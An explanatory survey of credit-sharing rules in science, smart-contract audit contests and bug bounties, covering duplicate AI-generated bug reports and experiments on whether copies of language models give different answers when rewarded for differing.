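Scientists usually give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom as a way of allocating effort among research programmes. He argues that the custom works especially well when later successes add little, as with a second report of the same software bug.

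For equally able researchers, the priority rule gives the same incentives as an equal split. Two people who would both solve a problem are equally likely to be first, so each expects half the credit. The rule makes their income riskier, but if they care only about their average income, it doesn't spread them across more problems than an equal split would.

### Two researchers and two projects

*Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2011) models researchers who choose among projects. Each project has an importance and a chance of success, and the researchers who succeed on a project split credit equal to its importance.

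Suppose two researchers each succeed with probability 0.5, independently, on whichever project they choose. The first project is worth 10 and the second 6. If both choose the first, a researcher who succeeds gets 10 when the other fails and 5 when the other succeeds, so each expects 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75. A researcher who moved alone to the second project would expect 0.5 × 6 = 3, so both stay. At least one of them then solves the first project 75% of the time, for a total expected value of 7.5. If they separated, the total would be 5 + 3 = 8.

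More generally, if each researcher succeeds with probability *p*, separating is worthwhile when the second project is worth more than 1 − *p* times the first. Under the equal split, a researcher moves only if the second project is worth more than 1 − *p*/2 times the first. In the example, these thresholds are 5 and 7.5, so both researchers stay on the first project when they should separate if the second is worth between 5 and 7.5. Below 5, duplication is better. For example, if the second project were worth 4, two researchers on the first would produce 7.5 on average, while separating would produce 7.

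### Correcting the split by distorting credit

Kleinberg and Oren show that a community can be more productive when fashionable topics get disproportionate credit or famous researchers get a disproportionate share of it, though people often complain about both. They also show that a designer can use either distortion to bring about the best allocation. The table applies several rules to the example.

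| Rule | Expected credit for joining the other researcher on the first project | Expected credit for working alone on the second | Do they separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 3.75 | 3 | No |
| All credit to the first to succeed | 3.75 | 3 | No |
| Equal split, with credit for the second project raised to 8 | 3.75 | 4 | Yes |
| One favoured researcher gets 90% if both succeed | 2.75 for the other researcher | 3 | Yes |
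| Exclusive reward | 2.50 | 3 | Yes |

One researcher moves to the second project if its credit is above 7.5. If the credit is above about 13.3, the other moves too, leaving both on the less important project. Favouring one researcher works if that person gets more than 80% of the credit when both succeed.

To choose the right credit, the designer must know how important the projects are, how likely they are to succeed and how many researchers there are. A credit of 12 for the second project works for two researchers. With three, it draws two of them to the second project, for an expected value of 9.5. Without any distortion, two would choose the first project and the expected value would be 10.5. Misjudging the chance of success also does harm. If two researchers succeed only 30% of the time, both should work on the first project, but a credit of 9 for the second would draw one of them away.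 Collet and Korman point out that the exclusive reward doesn't require knowing the number of researchers. They also object that the second method pays people differently for the same work.

In a course project, *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) identify the distress of being "scooped", or beaten to a result, as a less centralized correction. In the example, the two researchers choose different projects if each suffers a loss worth more than 1.5 whenever the other succeeds on the same project. For identical researchers who settle on definite choices, a suitable penalty lowers the price of anarchy from as much as 2 to below 1.5.

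Carmon and colleagues also doubt that a second discoverer halves the credit, since later papers tend to cite both. If fifty researchers were certain to succeed and each kept 90% of the full credit for a shared discovery, they would all choose a project worth 1.12 and ignore 49 others worth 1 each.

### Researchers with different abilities

Changing the credit for each project may not be enough to produce the best assignment when researchers have different abilities. Suppose project A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. A strong researcher succeeds 90% of the time on A and always on B, while a weaker one succeeds 50% of the time on A and 20% on B. The best assignment puts the strong researcher on A and the weaker one on B, for an expected value of 9.8. If researchers split credit equally when both succeed on the same project, B's credit must be at least 1.375 times A's to keep the weaker researcher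 on B. But the strong researcher leaves A as soon as B's credit exceeds A's, so no choice of project credits works. Keeping the original credits of 10 and 4 but giving the strong researcher all the credit when both succeed does work here.

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, note that Kleinberg and Oren found cases that adjusting credit can't fix. Even when suitable rewards exist, they may be hard to compute. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016) cites a related game in which finding them is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

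Researchers can also join a race too readily. In an example from Bergstrom and colleagues, Alice is twice as productive as Bob, and whoever solves a problem first wins 20. Joining costs 4, plus the value of the other research a participant gives up. Working alone, Alice expects a net gain of 11. If Bob joins, he expects to gain 1 and her expected gain falls to 6. Their combined expected gain drops from 11 to 7, while the expected time to a solution falls by a third. Whether Bob should join depends on how much society values the earlier solution, but he doesn't consider that when deciding.

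### Paying for replication

Strevens's argument assumes that the first success needs no further confirmation. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that many findings don't hold up when others repeat the work, and that the priority rule systematically discourages anyone from repeating it.

Suppose a result in the 10-and-6 example is worth something only once both researchers have reached it independently. Researchers on separate projects then produce nothing of value, while two on the first project produce an expected value of 2.5. The priority rule gives the second researcher no credit for the confirmation. The exclusive reward is worse, because it goes only to unconfirmed results. The equal split rewards both researchers, but it gives a lone discoverer twice as much as one whose result a colleague has confirmed. A sponsor that needs confirmation would do better to reward it separately.

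### When secrecy pays

Competition for credit can also make researchers hide their progress. Suppose two equally fast researchers are working on a problem with two equally hard steps, and all the credit goes to whoever finishes first. One of them solves the first step. If she publishes it, her rival catches up, and she has a 50% chance of finishing first. If she keeps it secret, her chance is 75%, because her rival still has to complete both steps. Secrecy also makes the expected wait for the solution 50% longer.

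*Re-incentivizing Discovery* recommends dividing large projects into many small subtasks and giving credit for each in proportion to its difficulty. If each step here earned half the credit, the researcher could expect 75% of the total by publishing the step she has finished. By keeping it secret, she could expect 62.5% if her rival would publish the same step after finishing it, and at most 75% if her rival would hide it too.

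Bergstrom and colleagues show that credit for partial results can slow a discovery down. Some researchers may solve the easy early steps, collect the credit and leave, although they would have stayed to the end if credit came only with the full solution.

Rumours of a competitor's success can push researchers to publish early. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), the mathematician Dor Minzer heard on 11 September 2026 that OpenAI might have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. Minzer and two doctoral students had proved a weaker, related result and were still writing it up. Three days later they posted a 95-page manuscript, with a note that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not. OpenAI released its stronger result on 6 October.

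### AI systems that reach the same result

The biologists Vale and Hyman argue that races become more common as more scientists use the same information to answer fairly obvious next questions. Researchers who put the same question to the same AI model are an extreme case. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes such a case from July 2026. The problem was to find an efficient form of unclonable encryption that doesn't rely on unproven assumptions. Unclonable encryption uses quantum states to stop an eavesdropper from turning one encrypted message into two readable copies.

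Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, had both heard the problem in a talk that month. Ragavan worked on it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, checking and redirecting the model every two hours. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth ran the same model inside a system built at UCLA to propose and criticize solutions. Both efforts produced a proof, and the two papers were submitted three hours and 18 minutes apart.

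Ananth and Sahai would have received all the credit under a strict priority rule, but the three researchers merged their papers into *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026). The paper states that the model found the construction and proof in separate conversations with the authors, who take full responsibility for the contents. Anne Broadbent and several collaborators arguably deserved some of the credit too, since they had already published essentially the construction that the model first proposed to Ananth and Sahai. The new contribution was the proof that this construction was secure enough.

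Other researchers soon began working in the same area. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026), posted in August, lists two other teams that independently generalized Ananth and Sahai's proof at the same time as its own team did.

Credit was harder to settle in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year privately using AI models on related equations, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough, and about 10,000 agents reached a proof in 88 hours.

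Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's model also solved the pair's related problem, by a different method. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's approach and used it for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI denied this. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI had offered to release the results together and recognize the pair's priority, but Buckmaster said that an OpenAI researcher wanted to leave Alpöge off a possible joint paper because he worked for a competitor. The Pioneer reports that the participants' accounts of their private conversations differ.

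When two companies duplicate a result, they can also help confirm it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic had other instances of the same models review its formal proof and compare it with the printed version. Copies of one model may miss the same errors, so a second company's result is better evidence than agreement among the copies.

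## Security audit contests and bug bounties

An audit contest pays outsiders to look for flaws in a program before attackers find them. Most contests concern smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The owner publishes the code and promises a fixed prize pot, and participants have a few weeks to submit what they find. Judges discard invalid reports, grade the rest by severity, and group those that describe the same flaw. Everyone who reported a flaw earns points for it, and the platform divides the pot in proportion to points.

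A program can contain dozens of flaws, so participants can avoid duplicate findings by reading different parts of the code. But as in scientific research, a second reader of the same part may catch flaws the first one missed.

### How contests divide the pot

Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* gives 10 points for a high-severity flaw and 3 for a medium one if only one person reports it. Two people who report the same high-severity flaw get 4.5 points each, and three get 2.7 each. These figures fit the formula

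10 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of people who reported the flaw. Dividing by *n* is an equal split, and the other factor removes a tenth of the flaw's remaining points for each duplicate.

CodeHawks' *Payouts* uses the same formula, with 5 points for a high-severity flaw and 1 for a medium one. Code4rena, which introduced these contests, originally used 0.9 too, but the latest version of its rules, *Awarding*, uses 0.85. AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* reports that Code4rena plans to shut down.

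At AgentArena, a platform run by the blockchain company Nethermind, the competitors are AI agents. Several agents analyse the same code under the same conditions, an AI arbiter evaluates their findings, and a human auditor reviews the results, according to Nethermind's *Adversarial AI auditing Lido smart contracts*. A high-severity finding starts with a weight of 16 and a medium one with 8. Each duplicate lowers the weight by 1, down to a minimum of 4 or 2, and the agents that made the finding split its reward equally. Nethermind's *Reward Distribution* gives this example, with a pot of 100 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar):

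| Finding | Severity | Agents that found it | Weight | Total reward | Reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 1 | 16 | 28.57 | 28.57 |
| B | High | 2 | 15 | 26.79 | 13.40 |
| C | High | 6 | 11 | 19.64 | 3.27 |
| D | Medium | 1 | 8 | 14.29 | 14.29 |
| E | Medium | 3 | 6 | 10.71 | 3.57 |

The weights add up to 56, so each unit of weight earns 100/56, or 1.7857 USDC. The documentation lists a rate of 1.6949, which is 100/59 and doesn't match its table. At that rate the agents would collect about 95 of the 100 USDC.

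The next table compares the rules for a high-severity flaw. It shows each finder's reward as a percentage of a lone finder's, excluding bonuses.

| Number of finders | Equal split | AgentArena | Cantina | Code4rena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 46.9% | 45% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 29.2% | 27% | 24.1% |
| 5 | 20% | 15% | 13.1% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 2.3% |

AgentArena subtracts the same amount at either severity, so its penalty is proportionally twice as large for medium findings. Two agents that share a medium finding get 43.8% each.

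Code4rena also adds 30% for the report the judges choose to publish, and it awards two bonuses, each worth a tenth of the pot for high and medium flaws. The Hunter bonus goes to whoever does best on flaws with fewer than five reports. The Gatherer bonus goes to whoever finds the most flaws, however many others found them, so it works against the rest of the scheme. In one of Code4rena's sample calculations, the only finder of a high-severity flaw receives 4,799 USDC, while an ordinary full-credit report of another high-severity flaw with 19 reports earns 17 USDC.

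### What a steeper split changes

These formulas lie between the equal split and the exclusive reward. Suppose a participant has time to find either a high-severity flaw that two others will also report or a medium-severity one that nobody else will. An equal split would give 3.33 points for the high-severity flaw and 3 for the medium one. Cantina's formula would give 2.7 for the high-severity flaw and 3 for the medium one, so the participant would do better with the medium one.

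The improvement in coverage is modest. In the earlier game with findings worth 3 and 2, the expected coverage from two identical agents is 3.67 with Cantina's factor and 3.69 with Code4rena's, compared with 3.60 under the equal split and 3.80 under the exclusive reward. These figures assume that a point is worth a fixed amount of money, which is roughly true in a contest with many findings.

The owner saves no money when several participants report the same flaw, because the pot is fixed. Duplicate reports reduce the total points awarded for that flaw, so each remaining point is worth more.

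### One person posing as several

Code4rena says its scoring is meant to resist Sybil attacks, in which one person takes part under several names. In *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, the pseudonymous auditor Drastic Watermelon (2025) found that the shrinking reward resists them only when nobody else has reported the flaw.

Under Cantina's rule, a lone finder of a high-severity flaw gets 10 points for submitting it once and 2 × 4.5 = 9 for submitting it twice. But if a rival has also reported the flaw, a second submission raises the person's points from 4.5 to 2 × 2.7 = 5.4 and lowers the rival's from 4.5 to 2.7. An equal split would discourage duplicate submissions less, because a lone finder who submitted twice would still get 10 points, and a finder with one rival would go from 5 to 6.67.

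More generally, suppose that *m* other people have reported the flaw and that each duplicate multiplies its points by *r*. Submitting it twice instead of once multiplies a person's points by

2*r* × (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2).

With *r* = 0.9, this is 0.9 when there are no rivals, 1.2 with one rival, and nearly 1.8 with many. A second submission would be unprofitable against one rival only if *r* were at most 0.75, and against any number of rivals only if *r* were at most 0.5. At *r* = 0.5, two honest finders would get only 2.5 points each.

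In CodeHawks' own example, three auditors share a $30,000 pot, and all three have reported the same high-severity flaw. If the auditor with the fewest points had also submitted that flaw under a second name, that auditor's prize would have risen from about $5,500 to $6,500, at the expense of the other two.

When two people find the same flaw, each earns more points by submitting it twice, whatever the other does. But under Cantina's rule, if both submit twice, each gets 3.65 points instead of the 4.5 they would get if both submitted once.

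A cheat's main obstacle is not knowing whether a rival has found the same flaw. If there can be at most one rival, submitting the finding a second time raises the cheat's expected reward only when the chance of a rival is above about 53% under Cantina's rule, or about 73% under Code4rena's. But some platforms judge reports while the contest is still running, which tells participants which of their findings are duplicates. Drastic Watermelon gives the example of someone who learns that a high-severity flaw has three reports, including their own. By filing two more, they raise their points from 2.7 to 3.94.

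Platforms may also ask for identity or tax documents, and judges may notice that several reports are written alike. Drastic Watermelon thinks these practical hurdles protect the contests better than the formula does. Similar writing would be a weaker clue at AgentArena, where machines produce all the entries. If a developer entered a second copy of an agent and both copies found the same bug, their combined weight would be 15 instead of the 16 a single copy would earn if no one else found it. If one rival also found it, the developer's weight would rise from 7.5 to 9.33. A limit on entries per developer would prevent this duplication more reliably than the duplicate penalty does.

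### How many participants it takes

Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* used about three years of Code4rena reports to measure how much of the work was redundant. For each contest, it calculated the size of the smallest group of participants who together found every reported flaw. Over the period, the number of participants per contest almost doubled, but the size of this group stayed about the same.

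This doesn't mean the owners could have done without the rest, because nobody knows who will be in the smallest group until the contest is over. The group covers only the flaws that somebody reported. A bigger crowd may find more flaws, and the smallest group that covers them can stay the same size if each member found several.

The analysis then ranked auditors by skill and added them to each contest one at a time, starting with the best. The value of the flaws found rose quickly at first, then kept rising more slowly. When one of the ten highest-ranked auditors took part in a contest, the flaws that auditor alone found made up 8.9% of the contest's value on average, with a high-severity flaw counting three times as much as a medium one. This share is the auditor's difference reward. Because the ranking came from the same contests, the figure may somewhat overstate how these auditors would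 do in new ones.

Since Code4rena's rule changed little over time, these data can't show whether a different rule would have spread people out better. Len (2024) argues in *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions* that the existing incentives lead auditors to look for the high-severity flaws they specialize in and then move on to another contest. He says code may therefore go unread if it seems unlikely to contain a severe flaw that nobody else will find. He adds that when many people report the same minor flaw, each may receive less than a dollar. Len's employer sells conventional audits, and he gives no data on which parts of the code participants read.

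AI systems now do well in these contests but may not earn much from them. Xue, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Shuttle*, entered an automated auditing system in a contest that ended in November 2026, with 896 participants and a pot of 50,000 dollars. It found 34 of the 72 high- and medium-severity flaws and came third, but won only 1,136 dollars, or 2.3% of the pot, probably because many others had reported the same flaws. Xue and colleagues treat one high-severity flaw as hard to find because only 13 participants reported it, but under Cantina's formula each of the 13 would get about 2% of the points a lone finder would get. People may still enter such systems despite low rewards, since scanning a project cost about 5 dollars on average in earlier tests.

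In *Piloting Continuous AI-Augmented Security on Lido Core*, Nethermind reports a trial on the code of Lido, a cryptocurrency service, in which AgentArena's competing agents found a wider set of issues in 24 hours than the company's other methods. Nethermind is evaluating its own product, and its report doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of using several different agents.

Contestants have a reason to hide their findings, since every duplicate reduces the points they earn. Agents on the same team can share what they know. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents chose their own targets, specialized and checked one another's work, and found many issues that agents with separate assignments had missed. The two methods' findings overlapped surprisingly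 little, so using both would have found more than either alone.

### Paying only the first reporter

Bug bounties usually have no closing date, and they pay a reward for each new flaw only to the first person who reports it. This is the priority rule from science. Equally fast hunters earn the same on average as they would under an equal split, but they have to hurry. In Cantina's contests, the time a report arrives doesn't affect its score, and Cantina encourages participants to spend time on a good explanation.

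A hunter gains nothing by reporting a flaw again under a second name, because only the first report earns anything. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, prove a related result for contests in which each entry improves on the last, such as contests to make a program faster. Extra identities are useless there if the scores are exact and each entry earns a reward for the progress it adds. They can help when prizes depend on rank. Zanolini and Le applied one contest's published prize schedule to the record of one of its tracks, and found that a winner could have collected 9,600 dollars instead of 6,000 by entering under two names.

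Attracting more hunters to a bounty can make it less likely that anyone finds the flaw. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models people who decide whether to put effort into searching for a single flaw, with the prize going to one randomly chosen finder. As more people join the pool, each has a smaller chance of winning and becomes less willing to search.

Suppose everyone who searches finds the flaw, and searching costs each person about 60% of the prize. A lone hunter always searches. With two potential hunters, each searches about 80% of the time, and at least one finds the flaw 96% of the time. The chance that anyone finds it falls to 86% with three potential hunters and to about 68% with a very large crowd.

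Gersbach and colleagues also show that a single prize makes success more likely than dividing the same sum into several prizes. If the sponsor reserved part of the money for a second finder, someone who found the flaw alone would receive less, and fewer people would search. But a sponsor that also considers how much it pays out may still prefer several prizes.

If AI cuts the cost of searching from 60% to 10% of the prize, then in the same model the average number of people in a large crowd who search rises from about 1.1 to 10. Someone almost certainly finds the flaw, and the sponsor receives about ten reports of it.

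A bounty's total cost also grows with the number of different flaws people find, whereas a contest's pot is fixed. TYPO3, a project that makes software for managing websites, ended its public bounty in September 2026 after using up the year's budget.

### The same tools finding the same bugs

Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer, described a rise in reports to the kernel's private mailing list for security bugs in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026). Two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. It then received about ten a week, an increase Tarreau attributed to worthless AI-generated reports. Since the start of 2026, it had received 5 to 10 a day, most of them correct. The maintainers had also begun to see duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before.

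Tarreau (2026) reported in *Documentation*, a mailing-list exchange with Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, that by 6 May the list was getting up to three reports of the same issue within two days. Torvalds proposed treating any security bug found with ordinary AI tools as public, because others could find it just as easily. Tarreau agreed in nearly every case but wanted to allow exceptions. He had used such tools himself and thought the results depended a lot on luck and on how a person worked with the tool. He added that most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional.

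Later that month, Torvalds called the private list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*). Maintainers were spending their time on duplicates and on bugs they had fixed weeks earlier, partly because people can't see what others have reported to a private list. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat bugs they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug at once, "often on the same day". It asks them not to publish the code that triggers the bug.

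More reports and slow repairs would produce more duplicates even if everyone searched independently, so similar tools are not the only possible cause. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman argues that language models have made finding and reporting bugs much easier, but have not made fixing them easier to the same extent. On Tarreau's figures, reports rose roughly twentyfold in two years, so the number of pairs of reports that could coincide rose about 400-fold.

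Still, the duplicates suggest that people are finding bugs from a small pool. Fifty reports in a week form 1,225 pairs. If each report were a random draw from a set of equally findable bugs, one matching pair a day, or seven a week, would imply a set of about 175 bugs, which is very few for a program with tens of millions of lines of code. The tools may be directing people to the same places, or some bugs may be much easier to find by any method.

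Most of these reporters were not competing for a shared reward, so they had no financial reason to look where others didn't. The Linux accounts are therefore evidence that people with similar tools find the same things, but they don't show how people respond to a split reward. Experiments that reward copies of a model for differing from each other test this more directly.

Even so, a contest's defence against false identities would be weaker if contestants tended to find the same bugs. Torvalds wrote that if someone finds a bug with AI, "the chances are somebody else found it too" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow*). If that chance is above 53%, a contestant under Cantina's rule could profit by submitting the bug under two identities, even without any information from the judges.

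### How platforms have responded

HackerOne, a large bug bounty platform, now reviews reports sooner when the reporter has a record of valid, reproducible and non-duplicate findings. Its chief executive explains that the people who check reports have become the scarce resource (Sprague, 2026, *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*). A hunter who often submits duplicates therefore waits longer, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid.

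Sprague also argues that people who rely on the same few models share their blind spots, and that running one model a hundred times gives only variations of one kind. She says easy findings now pay less, although researchers earned more than $47 million through the platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. The growth fits her claim that human hunters remain valuable, but the total doesn't show how much of the work AI did, and HackerOne has a commercial interest in the claim.

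Other changes target invalid reports, which, unlike duplicates, describe flaws that don't exist or can't cause harm. In May 2026, GitHub revised its bounty to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports, according to *Ulysses* (2026). The same paper says that incorrect AI-generated reports made up about 20% of submissions to the bounty for curl, a widely used file-transfer tool. The curl project ended that bounty in January 2026. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), which studies how anti-spam measures affect software companies' profits, also cites deposits that hunters must pay to submit a report.

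Splitting the reward does little to deter invalid reports. Nethermind says that AgentArena's duplicate penalty discourages spam, but an agent that invents a flaw nobody else reports avoids that penalty. The judges have to reject the report, and the agent loses only the effort of writing it. A deposit could deter invalid reports. If hunters also lost it for duplicates, they would have a reason to avoid flaws that others had probably found.

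Code4rena once dealt with duplicates from automated tools by paying for those findings separately. Its *Historical info* describes a "bot race" held in the first hour of each contest. Judges chose the best automated report, and Code4rena shared it with all participants within a day of the contest's start. Issues that the best tools had found then no longer qualified for awards, so participants couldn't all claim a share for running similar software. They also knew which flaws to skip, which a split reward doesn't normally reveal until the contest is over. Code4rena later stopped accepting these reports.

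## Language models rewarded for correct answers that others did not give

When everyone hunting for bugs uses the same AI tool, rewarding unique findings works only if each person can get different results from it. Raghavan studies this problem with players who each draw one answer from a language model. As before, a power, here called γ (gamma), sets how sharply the reward falls when players give the same answer. Setting γ to 1 gives the equal split, and setting it to infinity gives the exclusive reward.

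### What a user can change

Raghavan assumes that players can make a model's answers more or less varied but can't change which answers are more likely than others. For example, if a model asked for a fish beginning with S gives "salmon" more often than "swordfish", the assumption is that it will do so whatever the prompt and settings.

For temperature, this follows almost directly from the definition. A model gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a score ℓ, and at temperature τ picks it with probability proportional to e^(ℓ/τ). A word that is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is twice as likely at a temperature of 2 and only slightly more likely at very high temperatures, but the order never reverses. Longer answers can sometimes change order, because temperature acts on each piece separately.

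The fixed order matters when a model ranks a bad answer above a good one. Suppose its three most likely answers are valid, invalid and valid, in that order. Under the exclusive reward, two players would ideally choose between the two valid answers at random, producing 1.5 different valid answers on average. But neither player can give the third answer more often than the second. In equilibrium, each gives the first answer 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, and together they produce only 1.2 different valid answers on average. The wrong answers are a side effect of trying to be different, and the reward gives players no incentive to give a false answer on purpose.

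### Competition and variety

Under these conditions, Raghavan proves that players choose more varied answers when there are more players or when γ is higher. "More varied" means that, for every number *m*, the *m* most common answers make up the same share of the total or a smaller one. In the proof, another player joins and nobody adjusts at first. Common answers then earn a smaller reward than rare ones because they are more crowded, so players gain by shifting towards the rare ones.

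Except under the exclusive reward, the answers are still less varied than would be best for the group, as in the 3-and-2 game.

With very many players, each answer's frequency becomes proportional to its value raised to the power 1/γ. If two answers are worth 4 and 1, players give the more valuable one 80% of the time under the equal split and 67% of the time when γ is 2. Coverage would be highest at 50%, but the difference hardly matters because so many players almost always produce both answers.

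Competition can also change which model is best to use. Suppose three answers are worth 10, 9 and 9. One model ranks the 10 first but ranks both 9s below many worthless answers, while another ranks the two 9s first. A lone player uses the first model. With three players under the equal split, one uses the first model and earns 10. The other two use the second model, choose between the 9s at random and expect 6.75 each. Either of them would earn only 5 by switching to the first model.

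### Six models playing Scattergories

Raghavan tested these predictions with six small open models, of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 25 combinations of a letter and a category, such as B and "Fish" or Z and "Kinds of soup". A seventh model judged whether the answers were valid. Raghavan drew 2,000 answers from each model for each combination at temperatures from 0 to a maximum between 1.3 and 2.0, in steps of 0.05, and used them to calculate how groups of 1 to 15 players would score under the equal split and which temperature they would settle on. The experiment therefore shows what strategic users would do with a model, not how a model responds to a reward.

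The equilibrium temperature rose with the number of players and with γ. It was generally below the temperature best for the group, but the resulting loss was small. In a few cases, such as four players using Phi-3.5, there was no single temperature that all the players would keep.

A lone player does best at a temperature of 0, where Llama 3.1 gives a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. But at that temperature all copies of a model give the same answer, so 15 players using Llama 3.1 would earn about 0.06 points each. When more players compete and raise the temperature to avoid duplicating answers, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 overtake Llama 3.1. At high temperatures, many of the additional answers Llama 3.1 gives are wrong, while the other two models give a wider range of valid answers. Raghavan suggests that Llama 3.1's more extensive later training may have made it favor a single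 best answer, but didn't test this.

Given a choice between Llama 3.1 and Phi-3.5, most players in the larger groups chose Phi-3.5. When everyone used the same model, Llama 3.2 earned less than Llama 3.1 at every level of competition, but some players still chose it when both were available. A benchmark that tests one model at a time would not show how players choose between models.

The scores have some weaknesses. They overstate variety because "swordfish" and "sword fish" counted as different answers, and the judge was a small language model.

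Raghavan found a similar pattern with four image generators. Each player chose a generator to draw an app icon from a written description, and the player whose image was closest to the real icon took the whole reward. As the number of players grew, they spread over more generators, including ones that were worse on average. The results depended on how Raghavan measured closeness. CogView4 was the best generator on average under one measure, but no player chose it under another.

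Raghavan tested the assumption about prompts separately. Each of the six language models answered under 11 prompts, ten of them written by commercial chatbots, at three temperatures. A standard clustering program grouped the 198 combinations of model, prompt and temperature by how similarly they ranked the answers, and its six groups matched the six models exactly. They still matched after Raghavan added three prompts that asked for less obvious answers. This shows that changing the model affects the rankings more than changing the prompt does, though prompts may still have an effect. The comparison also left out answers that came up fewer than 10 times in 9,900 responses, which a player trying to be different might want to use.

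### Copies told to give different answers

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when told about a reward. They asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. In the first condition, participants only had to give a valid answer. In the second, they earned a reward for giving the same answer as a partner, and in the third for giving a different one. People could win a dollar, while the models' prompt only mentioned a reward. Each model answered every question 50 times in each condition.

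In the third condition, two players choose among equally valuable answers and the reward is exclusive. Any real city is a valid answer, so a player can give a different answer from the other player and still be correct. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| Pair | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
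| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Models paired across the whole set | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of a model are much better than people at coordinating on the same answer, but much worse at choosing different answers from each other. At these rates, each copy in a group of ten would give the same answer as 2.4 others on average, compared with about 0.4 for each person in a group of the same size.

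The drop from 58% to 27% may overstate the reward's effect, because the prompts that mentioned a reward also included an instruction to think thoroughly, which the plain question lacked. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the plain question for 14 of the models, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% without any reward for differing.

Agreement also varied widely between models. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed at least 92% of the time in all three conditions. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time when rewarded for differing, the lowest rate of any model but still well above the human rate. The ten models that reason step by step before answering averaged 17%, compared with 44% for the other six. The answers date from November 2025, so newer models may do better.

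The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them worked out what the task required. When they were rewarded for differing, their reasoning was mainly about finding obscure answers, but copies looking for an obscure answer tend to find the same one. When asked to name a colour without this reward, the models answered "blue" 78% of the time and "teal" 2% of the time. With the reward, "teal" became the most common answer, at 26%, and "blue" fell out of the top five. Contrary to Raghavan's assumption, a prompt can therefore reorder a model's answers, but it does so in much the same way for every copy.

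Ballestero and colleagues use hiring to illustrate the drawback of such agreement. Two firms choose from the same applicants and together have jobs for half of them. Half of the applicants are highly productive. Each firm's AI agent can assess either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If both agents read the same documents, they overrate the same people, and 69% of those hired are highly productive. If one reads CVs and the other reads cover letters, the figure is 73%.

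### Models that state their own odds

Language models' trouble with randomizing doesn't affect the two-player tests by Sinishaw and colleagues. Each model writes a probability for every option, and the researchers calculate the score from those probabilities, so the model never has to choose at random.

Suppose two players choose between two options, and each earns a point only if their choices differ. The symmetric equilibrium scores 0, and a model reaches it with its copy by writing 50% for each option. A score of −0.5 means that both copies put about 85% on the same option. Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 4B and the Gemma 3 12B mentioned earlier averaged below −0.5 across games of this type. Their low scores therefore come from writing probabilities that were too uneven, not from an inability to randomize.

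The same similarity helps when agents gain from acting alike. Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in two games that reward mutual cooperation. Across the two-player games, results depended much more on the type of game than on the number of options. Larger open models weren't consistently better than smaller ones.

Larger groups did worse. Sinishaw and colleagues also divided four to six copies into two teams and had them play several games, including a congestion game in which both teams earn less as more agents use the same resource. With two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5 in that game, but eight of the other nine models scored below 0. With three options, even those two scored slightly below 0. The two commercial models, which had done best in pairs, didn't take part because of the cost. All the games lasted a single round. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026)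 points out that in a repeated game, agents can also respond to past outcomes.

### What makes copies differ

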